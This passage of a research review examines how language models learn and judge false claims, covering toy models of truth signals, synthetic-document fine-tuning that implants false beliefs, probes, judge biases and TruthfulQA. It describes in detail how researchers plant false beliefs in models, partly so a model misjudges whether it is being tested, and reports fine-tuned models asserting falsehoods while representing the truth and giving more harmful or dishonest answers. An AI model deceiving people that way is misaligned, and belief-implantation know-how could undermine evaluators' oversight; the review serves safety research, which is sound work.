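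To check whether falsehoods cluster, they used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of articles in which annotators had labelled each event mention as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened (negative), or something less definite. Of the 71,274 mentions labelled as certain either way, 2.09 per cent were negative. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be negative in 0.044 per cent of cases. The actual figure was 0.09 per cent, so when one mention is negative, the chance that another in the same article is also negative rises from about 2 to 4 per cent.

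This is weak evidence about falsehoods, because the labels describe events, not the article's accuracy. A sentence such as "The meeting did not take place" contains a negative event but may be true. The figures show that articles that mention one event that didn't happen are more likely to mention another, but not whether false claims on the web cluster in the same way.

The rest of the argument rests on a toy model. Each training example contains two subjects with an answer after each, such as two countries and their capitals. With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise, both are random. If the first answer is wrong, the model should expect a random second answer instead of the correct one. With many possible answers, knowing whether an example is true reduces the average loss on the second answer by

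$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho) \ln (1-\rho).$$

The gain is largest when half of the examples are true, at 0.69. When 99 per cent are true, it is only 0.06.

Even this small gain was enough for a one-layer model to develop an internal signal for truth. The model first memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps. For a long time afterwards, it predicted a correct second answer even in false examples. After about 7,500 steps, a linear probe could suddenly tell true examples from false ones. At around the same time, the model began to predict the correct answer less confidently after a false statement.

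The signal comes from comparing the text with what the model has memorised. When the text pairs "France" with "Paris", the model's stored answer and the answer in the text largely cancel out, which leaves a short vector (a list of numbers used in the model's next step). If the text has "Rome" instead, they don't cancel and the vector is longer. The model then scales all vectors to the same length, which strengthens the prediction for the next country after a true statement and weakens it after a false one.

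The same two phases appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models with two to nine layers on simple English sentences. They also tested Llama-3-8B, a much larger model that had already been trained on ordinary text. The correct ending of a true sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false statements generally made the correct ending more probable again. The model's truth signal evidently influences its predictions, but this does not show that clustered falsehoods in its training text created the signal.

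In the toy model, "true" means the most frequent answer in the training text. If the web mostly dated Olympic basketball to 1925, a truth signal of this kind would mark that date as true. A truth signal can also help a model predict false text. When the signal marks a statement as false, the model may become more likely to continue with other falsehoods, since this reduces its loss on unreliable text.

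### Count, consistency, source and truth

When a true claim has one coherent rival in the same kind of text, which one a model favours depends largely on how often each appears. Krestnikov's models gave both about the same probability when they were equally frequent, apart from the one unexplained exception, and increasingly favoured the false claim as it became more common.

When errors differ from one another, the total number of false statements matters less than how often each one appears. Four people who give four different wrong dates for the first Olympic basketball tournament do less damage than four who all wrongly say 1925. Widely repeated myths are usually like the second case, because people copy the same story from one another.

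The source of a claim can outweigh a small difference in frequency. If 1925 appears mostly in carelessly written posts and 1936 mostly in encyclopaedias, each mention of 1936 may have more influence on the model's answer. But the experiments with made-up newspapers suggest that this influence comes from a source's agreement with other text, so a formal, well-spelled source that repeats popular errors could have the same influence.

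None of these experiments shows that truth has an effect of its own. True answers do better when they agree with other text or fit a pattern the model can learn, and false answers can have the same advantages. In mathematics, thousands of other problems support the correct rule. A historical date has much less support, although reports of the 1936 Berlin Games and lists of medal winners could help a model connect basketball with the right year. The nine-point advantage of correct solutions over random errors might therefore be smaller for isolated facts.

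## Fine-tuning models on false claims

The models in the previous section were trained on both true and false answers to the same questions. Synthetic-document fine-tuning leaves out the true answers. Researchers start with a chatbot that already answers correctly, have another language model generate thousands of varied texts written as if a false claim were true, and train the chatbot further on those texts. Safety researchers use the method to study how a model behaves when it is wrong about its situation, for example when it does not identify a conversation as a test. A model that only recites the claim is of little use for this, so they have developed tests of how deeply a model adopts it.

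### An invented literature

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five false claims, using 40,000 documents for each. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. Another was that the drug Relyvrio had strong trial results and won unanimous backing from US regulators, although its approval was actually controversial and it later left the market.

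To produce such documents, Slocum and colleagues start with several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, these paragraphs include an invented discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades, a brain-scan study and a hedge fund that improved its forecasts. A language model then proposes types of document, comes up with ideas for each, writes the documents and revises them once.

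The documents are about 500 tokens long, so each claim gets 20 million tokens, or roughly 15 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 1,000 hours to read them.

Slocum and colleagues combine three tests into a score for how far a model adopts a claim:

- The model answers an open question on the subject, and another model judges whether the answer fits the false claim or the truth.
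- The model answers a multiple-choice question in which one option fits the false claim and another fits the truth.
- The model reads full descriptions of the true and the false world and picks the one that is more likely to be real.

False claims do worst on the third test, where the model has the true account in front of it.

Training on so much text about one subject also changes a model in ways that have little to do with truth. Minder and colleagues compared each model's activations before and after training, using the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. The difference alone usually revealed the subject of the training documents. When they amplified this difference in one model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about the science of cake baking. They suspect overfitting, because a model can reduce its loss by always representing the subject that all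 its training documents share. Mixing in ordinary web pages removed most of this effect, but it also made a 1-billion-parameter Llama model adopt the false claims less strongly.

Slocum and colleagues saw something similar in conversations. Models trained only on the documents sometimes brought up the planted claim when answering distantly related questions. They also sometimes named it when asked for something false they had recently learned, and about as often when asked for something true. The training had made the claim more prominent whether or not the model treated it as true. The main experiments included 40,000 ordinary web pages to limit this side effect.

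### Use, challenge and internal representation

In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, one at a time. The claims fell into four groups.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
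| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared this training with a prompt asserting the claim and with a direct edit to the model's weights. The prompt was the most convincing of 20 that Claude had written. The edit replaced a stored association, such as the one between cakes and 350 °F.

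Direct edits rarely carried over to related tasks. Prompted and trained models both used most of the false claims when writing code or making estimates, though less often when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. In one case, the false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although the documents were all in English, trained models gave the false answers just as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

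When the researchers challenged the models, the trained ones kept to the false claims more often than the prompted ones. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the trained models' adoption of the claims only slightly, but many prompted models went back to giving true answers. The same happened in a four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, which pointed out contradictions. Trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented world. When asked to find the error in a text that stated the claim, trained models usually missed it unless the claim was among the least plausible.

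Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues had a trained reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. This did not consistently make it less likely to adopt the claims, and it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question their own premises, so future models could do better.

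The researchers also fitted a linear probe to ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the planted claims. For most claims, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. But it often did the same for prompted models, which abandoned the claims when challenged, so the probe can't show that a model has durably adopted a claim.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths. They trained one smaller model on 20 false and 20 true claims, then fitted probes to separate true from false on these claims and 20 others. They fitted each probe to all the claims but one and tested it on the one left out. The probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as false, but they failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training and on three of the five about earlier events.

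The later events are weak evidence of a changed belief, because the model had never learned the truth about them. Even before fine-tuning, the model often preferred the false version, since what really happened was surprising. The three earlier events are stronger evidence. For the claims that the probes did pick out, the difference does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected a trace of that.

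### Plausible and implausible claims

Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims a model would adopt. Before training, they measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. An S-shaped curve based on the logarithm of this probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted adoption less well.

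A curve of this kind would appear if training on the documents multiplied the odds of every claim by about the same factor. If that factor were 1,000, a false claim that started with a probability of 1 per cent would rise to 91 per cent, but one that started at one in a million would rise only to about one in a thousand. The curve is consistent with this explanation but is not a test of it.

Fazio and colleagues make the same assumption about people in their simulation. People's ratings of absurd claims rise slightly with repetition but stay close to "definitely false". Some trained models went further and answered open questions as if a claim that contradicts basic knowledge were true, then dropped it under scrutiny. The difference may be due to the amount of text, since the people had read each absurd sentence only five times. It may also be due to the tests, because people rating a claim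 have to consider whether it is true, while a model given a physics problem only has to solve it.

### How many documents, and how varied

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents per claim. Models usually began to adopt the claims between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, open and multiple-choice questions showed that they had largely adopted the false technical claims and the false claims about earlier events. Adoption kept rising up to 40,000 documents for the least plausible claims and on the test that shows the model both the true and the false account.

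Far fewer exposures were enough for the invented biographies in web text, but a planted falsehood has to replace an answer the model has already learned. The models and training methods also differed, so the difference in exposures does not measure how much harder it is to replace a fact than to add one.

A larger set of documents brings both more repetition and more variety. To separate the two, Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training constant but used fewer different documents, so that a model might see 2,000 documents 20 times each instead of 40,000 once. This made little difference for the more plausible claims, but for one of the least plausible, the share of open-ended answers consistent with the falsehood fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

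The researchers also varied how different the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. In the least varied set, every document paraphrased the same description of the false world. Models trained on this set did about as well on direct questions as those trained on more varied sets, but were much less likely to use the claim in related tasks. Thousands of paraphrases can therefore change a model's answers, but the model needs texts that apply the claim in different settings to use it widely.

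### Asserting a claim while still representing the truth

A model can give false answers while its activations still represent the truth as true. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in Qwen3.6-27B in *Knowingly Wrong*. They chose 12 facts that the model had clearly learned, including the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and prepared two sets of false answers about each.

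For the first set, they instructed the model to answer as if the false claim, that Remain won by 52 to 48 per cent, were true, and never to acknowledge that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this was true. They then removed these instructions and trained the model on only the questions and answers.

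After either kind of training, the models asserted the false claim when asked new questions. To find out whether they still represented the truth, the researchers used a linear probe that gives statements a truth score *s*, and calculated

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ on unrelated prompts}}.$$

If *m* is positive, the true version still scores higher than the false one. Training on answers set in the alternative world made *m* negative for most facts, so the false version scored higher. *m* stayed positive more often after training on the instructed answers.

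The two sets covered the same kinds of question at similar length, so the difference is unlikely to come from how often the claim appeared. It must come from the content or wording of the answers, because the training data did not include the instructions. A model probably learns more from a coherent account of what followed from a Remain victory than from a series of wrong answers.

The models that kept representing the truth also gave more misaligned answers, such as harmful or dishonest ones, when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked them unrelated questions. Among models trained on the instructed answers, the rate of misaligned answers rose with *m*, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The researchers suggest that the conflict between a model's answers and what it represents as true causes the misalignment.

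The correlation alone is not strong evidence for this, because the facts differ in other ways. A blatant falsehood might both leave the model's knowledge of the truth intact and teach it to give absurd answers. Comparing the two training sets gives better evidence, because it keeps the fact the same. On each set of questions, the instructed answers caused more misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 facts. But the training sets also differed in style, and a simple classifier that counts words told them apart 89 per cent of the time.

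In a related experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to many questions, including mathematical problems. The models then wrote wrong answers to new problems but still preferred the right answer when choosing from a list. Whether such a model has accepted the falsehoods therefore depends on whether it is judged by its written answers or its choices. Wrong answers also became harder to distinguish from right ones with the probe. The researchers did not test synthetic documents, so their results don't show how often the models in the earlier experiments would write wrong answers but choose right ones.

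### Claims in the prompt and claims in the weights

Sutradhar and Roger tried to give false claims in a prompt the same influence as claims learned from documents. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, each document preceded by its claim in a marked field of the prompt. They then put a new claim in that field. For comparison, they trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

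An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9 per cent of the time. Training on 100 other claims raised the rate to 65 per cent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 per cent. This last model also came close to the separately trained ones on rough estimates and questions about a claim's consequences. But when a user insisted twice that the claim was wrong, the separately trained models were more likely to keep to it.

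Sutradhar and Roger also translated the models' intermediate activations into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model's activations produced many more of these words when its prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. A separately trained model's activations produced them for other false claims but not for the one it had learned. The model trained on many claims produced about as few for a false claim in the marked field as for a true one. This suggests that it did not flag the claim as false, though the low count does not prove that it represented the claim as true.

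The new claims in this experiment never appeared in the training documents, but after a single mention in the right field, the model reasoned from them as if it had already known them. A model can therefore pass some tests of deep adoption without repetition of the claim itself, if earlier training has taught it to treat whatever appears in that field as known. The result was weaker in a model with 27 billion weights, which acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases.

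The belief scores given earlier for different numbers of documents need correcting. The original model scored 0.08, and the model trained on one document per claim scored 0.21. The scores are for 80 claims that appeared only in the prompt, so they measure how well the model learned to adopt prompted claims in general, not how belief in a single claim grows with exposure.

### Repetition or evidence

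A person who spent 1,000 hours reading consistent accounts of cakes baked at 450 °F would have some reason to believe them. In the illusory truth experiments, participants see a bare sentence again with no new support for it. Training on synthetic documents is therefore closer to learning from testimony, although the testimony is fabricated. None of these studies repeated a single bare sentence that contradicts what the model learned earlier, which would be the closest match to the human experiments.

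To test which qualities of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that were vague, contradicted one another in places and contained gaps such as "[Name Here]". Adoption strengthened substantially when Claude revised them to be more consistent with the invented world or to describe that world more directly. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

The apparent authority of the sources also had little effect on adoption, which was about the same whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Unlike the conflicting sources in the previous section, every document here supported the same claim, so the model could not learn from the training text that one source was more reliable than another.

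This test does not show whether it matters that the documents seem to come from many independent authors. They were all based on the original description of the false world, and a careful reader who knew this would give 40,000 of them little more weight than one. The models had no direct information about this common source, though the original Llama model, when asked, rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written.

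Slocum and colleagues began each training document with a line stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also pointed out which parts were false. When asked, the models identified these documents as untrustworthy. Training on them still instilled the more plausible claims about as well as training on documents without warnings, and the warnings weakened only the claims that contradict basic knowledge. In people, clear feedback that a statement is false can reverse the effect of repetition, although labels alone change it little.

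An instruction to pretend worked much better. In one experiment, the training conversations began with a list of the false claims, a statement that they were false and an instruction to pretend otherwise. When the researchers removed this instruction after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used instructions to produce false answers, but they removed the instructions before training, and their models went on asserting the falsehoods. A model trained with the instruction can learn to give false answers only when it is present, but if the instruction is removed before training, nothing in the text distinguishes the false answers from the model's ordinary ones.

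## Whether models take predictable text to be true text

People judge a statement truer when it is easy to process, and repetition makes it easier. In a language model, a measurable counterpart to this ease is low surprisal, which means that the model assigns the text a high probability. Surprisal falls as a text recurs in training. If low surprisal also led a model to rate claims as truer, repeating a claim in training could raise its rating without adding any evidence for it.

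### Surprisal in place of ease

To correct for length, researchers usually average surprisal over the *N* tokens *u* of a text:

$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

Many papers report perplexity instead of the average surprisal *S*. Perplexity is *e* to the power of *S*, so an average surprisal of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, the same as if 20 tokens were equally likely at each step.

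*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) reports that surprisal predicts how easily people read a text well, whichever of many language models computes it. In *ContextBench* (2025), five people rated the fluency of 80 passages, and passages with lower average surprisal almost always got higher ratings (an absolute rank correlation of 0.94). But the passages ranged from incoherent to perfectly natural, so they were easier to rank than 80 competent sentences would be.

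Surprisal is an imperfect match for fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives an example of a text made up of repetitions that had one of the lowest perplexities. Surprisal also depends heavily on how common the words are. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, found that word frequency predicted people's ratings of metaphor novelty better than surprisal did. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, points to evidence that models which predict text better can be worse at predicting what people find hard to read. This last problem matters less here because the question is how a model's surprisal affects its own judgments.

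### A likely sentence that is false

A likely completion can make a sentence false when the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give the example of the unfinished sentence "The city of Paris is not in". LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, gave "France" the highest probability of any country, although any other country would have made the sentence true.

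Suppose a model gives France a probability of 0.9 after "Paris is in" and 0.2 after "Paris is not in", and in each case divides the rest equally among 100 other countries.

| Sentence | Probability of the last word | Surprisal of the last word | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.9 | 0.11 | True |
| Paris is in Japan | 0.001 | 6.91 | False |
| Paris is not in France | 0.2 | 1.61 | False |
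| Paris is not in Japan | 0.008 | 4.83 | True |

A model that treated low surprisal as a sign of truth would judge the first two sentences correctly and the last two incorrectly. Yet this model completes "Paris is not in" truthfully 80 per cent of the time. "France" is the most likely single ending only because the other 80 per cent is split among 100 countries.

Marks and Tegmark found that truth and log probability in LLaMA-2-70B correlated at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and 0.95 for those about the meaning of Spanish words. A model that judged only by likelihood would therefore appear accurate on these statements. Adding "not" changed the correlations to −0.63 and −0.89.

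### Judges that favour predictable text

Developers often use language models to judge the answers of other models. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models choose the better of two chatbot replies that people had already judged. Of the six models for which they could calculate perplexity, most favoured the reply with lower perplexity (the more predictable one), and four did so more strongly than people did. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people.

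For most of the six models, whether the judge had written one of the replies made little difference. Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggest that models favour their own writing because it is familiar to them. Two later studies count against familiarity as a full explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, where self-preference should have vanished if familiarity fully explained it. Self-preference nearly vanished on health questions (a ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no self-preference), but not on programming tasks (1.48). In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges showed no significant self-preference when they were not told whose work they were scoring. Labels naming the judge or another model as the source changed the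 scores of identical material, which familiarity can't explain.

A preference for one reply over another is not a truth judgment, since the better-written reply may be the false one. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested truth judgment more directly by asking models whether answers to factual questions were correct. Only 23 per cent of the answers were. Qwen3-8B accepted 58 per cent of them when it saw the answers alone, and 88 per cent when it also saw the reasoning that had led to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43 to 19 per cent, apparently because it found errors in the reasoning.

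Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit. Placing them at the start reduced acceptance from 91 to 61 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 49 to 18 per cent for GPT-4o. Placing them at the end had a smaller effect, reducing acceptance to 86 and 39 per cent. They conclude that fluency influences the verdict, but by fluency they mean coherence. A judge may reasonably distrust an argument that opens with irrelevant remarks, even if each sentence is predictable.

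### Conclusions a model already accepts

Familiar claims can also distort a model's reasoning. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models whether a conclusion followed from a premise. They replaced the original premises with random ones about the same people or things, so the right answer was almost always no. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply that he is a politician from Texas.

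The models wrongly answered yes about twice as often when the conclusion seemed to come from their training data (1.9 times as often for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on the original premises when relying on attestation would give the right answer, and 11 when it would give the wrong one. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ignore memorized information made little difference.

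Names seem to trigger a model's recall of its training text. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in valid inferences with others of the same type, the logic stayed the same, but the share that GPT-3.5 recognised as valid fell from 92 per cent to 67 with rare names and to 55 with common ones. Having more training text about a person or place apparently made it harder for the model to reason about unfamiliar claims involving them.

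*CogBias* (2026) likens the findings of McKenna and colleagues to the illusory truth effect, but their experiment did not measure repetition or surprisal. They tested whether a conclusion was attested by asking the model if the conclusion was true, false or unknown. The result therefore shows that a model's existing judgment of a claim affects its answer to a question about logic, but not how the model reached that judgment.

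A second bias in the same models is closer to an effect of frequency alone. When names were replaced by placeholders such as "location X", the models could hardly recognise any conclusion. They still wrongly answered yes 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the conclusion's wording was more common in English than the premise's. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found that fine-tuning on inference problems increased this reliance on frequency.

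They also suggest why this tendency can help. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and inferences often go from the specific to the general, as from "sprint" to "run". Frequency is therefore a useful but fallible cue to a valid inference, much as repetition can be a useful but fallible cue to truth outside the laboratory.

### Recognising a name

Models also have internal signals that distinguish known names from unknown ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found them in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into components that are easier to interpret. One component was active on known names, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on unknown ones, such as "20 Angry Men". Both responded this way to the names of films, songs, cities and basketball players.

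These signals affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the "unknown" component in the smallest Gemma 2 chatbot, it declined to answer nearly all of their questions, and also declined one about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the "known" component slightly reduced refusals, and in one case the model invented details about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

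A model's familiarity with a name, rather than with the claim being made, can therefore make it more willing to assert something. Ferrando and colleagues measured the familiarity signal at the last token of the name. These models process text from left to right, so the signal at that point can't depend on the rest of the sentence. It is equally strong for "12 Angry Men" whether the sentence goes on to name the right director or the wrong one.

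Token probabilities show a similar pattern. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), models generally gave the highest probabilities to the key words of ordinary statements, both true and false, followed by those of statements from fiction and then those of made-up statements. Familiarity may also lead a model to the wrong name. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), a model was given a prompt about Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, and gave the far better-known name Elon Musk.

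### Truth and likelihood inside a model

If models tracked only the likelihood of text, a probe for truth would actually detect likely text. Marks and Tegmark tested this with a control set of 10,000 texts that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. A probe trained on these texts to separate likely from unlikely endings was good at telling true from false in the plain statements about Spanish words, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide. It did worse than chance on some sets where likely statements tend to be false.

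Probes trained on true and false statements did better. After training only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, they classified the Spanish statements as true or false with more than 95 per cent accuracy in models with 13 and 70 billion weights. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether the wording could have revealed the answers. A classifier given only the words got 49 per cent right, against 97 per cent for the probes. The models evidently represent something about truth beyond likelihood and wording.

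The separation is weaker in smaller models. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was right 7 per cent of the time in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter model. The probe in the smaller model had therefore learned something that reverses when the relation does. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a similar trend for negation. Probes generalised to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B.

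A model's representation of truth also develops from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares two directions in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The first reverses when a statement contains "not", and the second marks truth with or without the "not". At layer 7, the first explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and the second about 10 per cent. By the middle layers, the second explained more than the first. The early signal groups "Paris is not in France" with "Paris is in France", as would a signal for close association or likely text.

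Marks and Tegmark also changed the models' activations while the models labelled Spanish statements as true or false. They moved the activations of false statements along a probe's direction and measured how much of the gap to true statements this closed, then did the reverse for true statements. The table shows the results for probes whose direction runs from one group's average to the other's.

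| Probe trained on | Model | False towards true | True towards false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | 13 billion | 85% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 70 billion | 81% | 95% |
| Likely and unlikely text | 13 billion | 70% | 54% |
| Likely and unlikely text | 70 billion | 68% | 27% |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence that likelihood can raise a model's truth judgments. A shift towards "likely" moved the model's judgments of false statements much closer to "true", although the probe's training data contained no factual claims. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the cause is the close match between truth and likelihood in the Spanish statements, but they list the result as unexplained. The result also depends on how the probe is fitted. With logistic regression, the same control texts gave only 5 and 8 per cent in the smaller model and 18 and 46 per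 cent in the larger one. Repeating the test on negated statements, where likely text tends to be false, would help to explain the result.

Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they can't tell whether their probes detect truth or common belief. This matters for popular myths, which are commonly believed but false.

### A colour-contrast experiment for models

Reber and Schwarz varied how easy statements were to read by printing them in different colours, without changing the words. A language model receives tokens without colours, so an equivalent experiment would have to change a statement's surprisal while keeping its meaning fixed, then ask the model how true the statement is.

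*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search systems favor predictable text. A language model rewrote documents at different temperatures. Lower temperatures produced more predictable versions, and people who checked the rewrites found little difference in quality. One search system gave the more predictable versions higher relevance scores. In three collections, the correlations between average perplexity and average score were stronger than −0.8.

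A stricter analysis of six systems, which again scored texts for relevance to a search rather than truth, gave weaker results. The expected negative effect appeared in 16 of the 18 combinations of system and collection, but was statistically significant in only 10 of those. The analysis also assumes that machine-written and human-written versions differ in score only because of their perplexity, not other features of their style.

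In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can still tell true statements from false ones when the wording is less predictable. They altered statements with typing errors, stray punctuation and the inverted word order of the film character Yoda. Then they trained probes on the altered statements and asked the models directly whether each one was true. In all four model families, true and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose. Translation into French or Spanish also had a large effect, but without a measurable rise in perplexity, so perplexity is not the whole cause.

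This is a different effect from the one in people. Repetition raises people's ratings of true and false statements alike, whereas Haller and colleagues measured how well a model tells the two apart. Invented ratings on a six-point scale show the difference:

| Possible result | True, easy wording | False, easy wording | True, hard wording | False, hard wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease raises truth ratings | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
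| Hard wording obscures the truth | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

In the first row, hard wording lowers the average from 3.9 to 3.6 but leaves the gap between true and false at 1.0. In the second row, the average stays at 3.9 and the gap shrinks to 0.2. A measure of separation detects only the second pattern. Haller and colleagues also recorded the probability that the models assigned to the answer "true", so their data could show whether the average changed as well.

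Typing errors raise surprisal, but they may also mark a text as coming from a careless source, and the models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned gave less weight to misspelled biographies. Rare synonyms would confound surprisal with word frequency. It might be cleaner to leave the statement unchanged and make its wording familiar to the model. Researchers could briefly train one model on sentences of the form "Archery became an Olympic discipline in 1900", about many sports but never basketball, and compare it with a model trained on the same facts in other words. The basketball sentence should then have lower surprisal in the first model, while both models have the same evidence about it.

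The truth rating must also be measured separately from the likelihood the model assigns to the statement. In many multiple-choice tests, researchers count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the scoring method itself favors familiar wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports, for example, that rewording the options in a set of English questions turned 102 of a small model's wrong answers into right ones and 149 of its right answers into wrong ones.

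Finally, the statements should include false ones that are predictable as text and true ones that are not. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses such a design for grammar, training probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. The negated statements about Paris would work for truth. If familiar wording raised truth ratings equally for true and false statements, but did not raise ratings of how interesting they are, the model would show an effect of ease like the one in people. If familiar wording did not change the ratings, any effect of repeating a claim in training would have to come from what the model learns about the claim itself.

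## Widely repeated falsehoods in deployed chatbots

Some falsehoods are common on the web because many people believe them, and others because a government pays to spread them. Researchers have tested models and chatbots on both kinds, mostly without knowing how often each claim occurred in the training text.

### A test built on popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that it can help. An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false statement, so "I don't know" was truthful.

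The best model was the largest version of GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to imitation. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it makes fewer errors caused by poor learning, such as mistakes in multiplication. But if the text often gives a false answer, a closer fit makes the model more likely to give that answer too. They call such answers imitative falsehoods.

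Lin and colleagues did not count how often the myths occurred in the training text, so their evidence that the models were imitating that text is indirect. They had dropped many draft questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the remaining questions could have exploited some quirk of GPT-3. But in another model family, which played no part in choosing the questions, larger models also did worse than smaller ones. Rewording the questions made little difference. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

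Some of the decline in truthfulness with model size comes from the scoring, which counts true but uninformative answers as truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Only 21 per cent of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the person's. Changing GPT-3's prompt affected how many of its answers were truthful, but not how many were both truthful and informative. The encouraging prompt therefore seems to have made GPT-3 more evasive without making it better at giving the right answer. Evasion can't explain the whole decline, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test.

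The benchmark has other weaknesses. The human score comes from one person, who answered 250 questions with internet access. Two outside researchers disagreed with 6 to 7 per cent of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that the researchers were mistaken in some of these cases. Like other tests scored by probability, the multiple-choice version can favour familiar wording. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have been trained on them.

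Newer models soon did better, though still much worse than the person. They included InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could also use a web browser. Today's chatbots usually have both training after pretraining and web search, and either can hide what a model learned from how often a claim appeared in its pretraining text.

### State media from training text to chatbot

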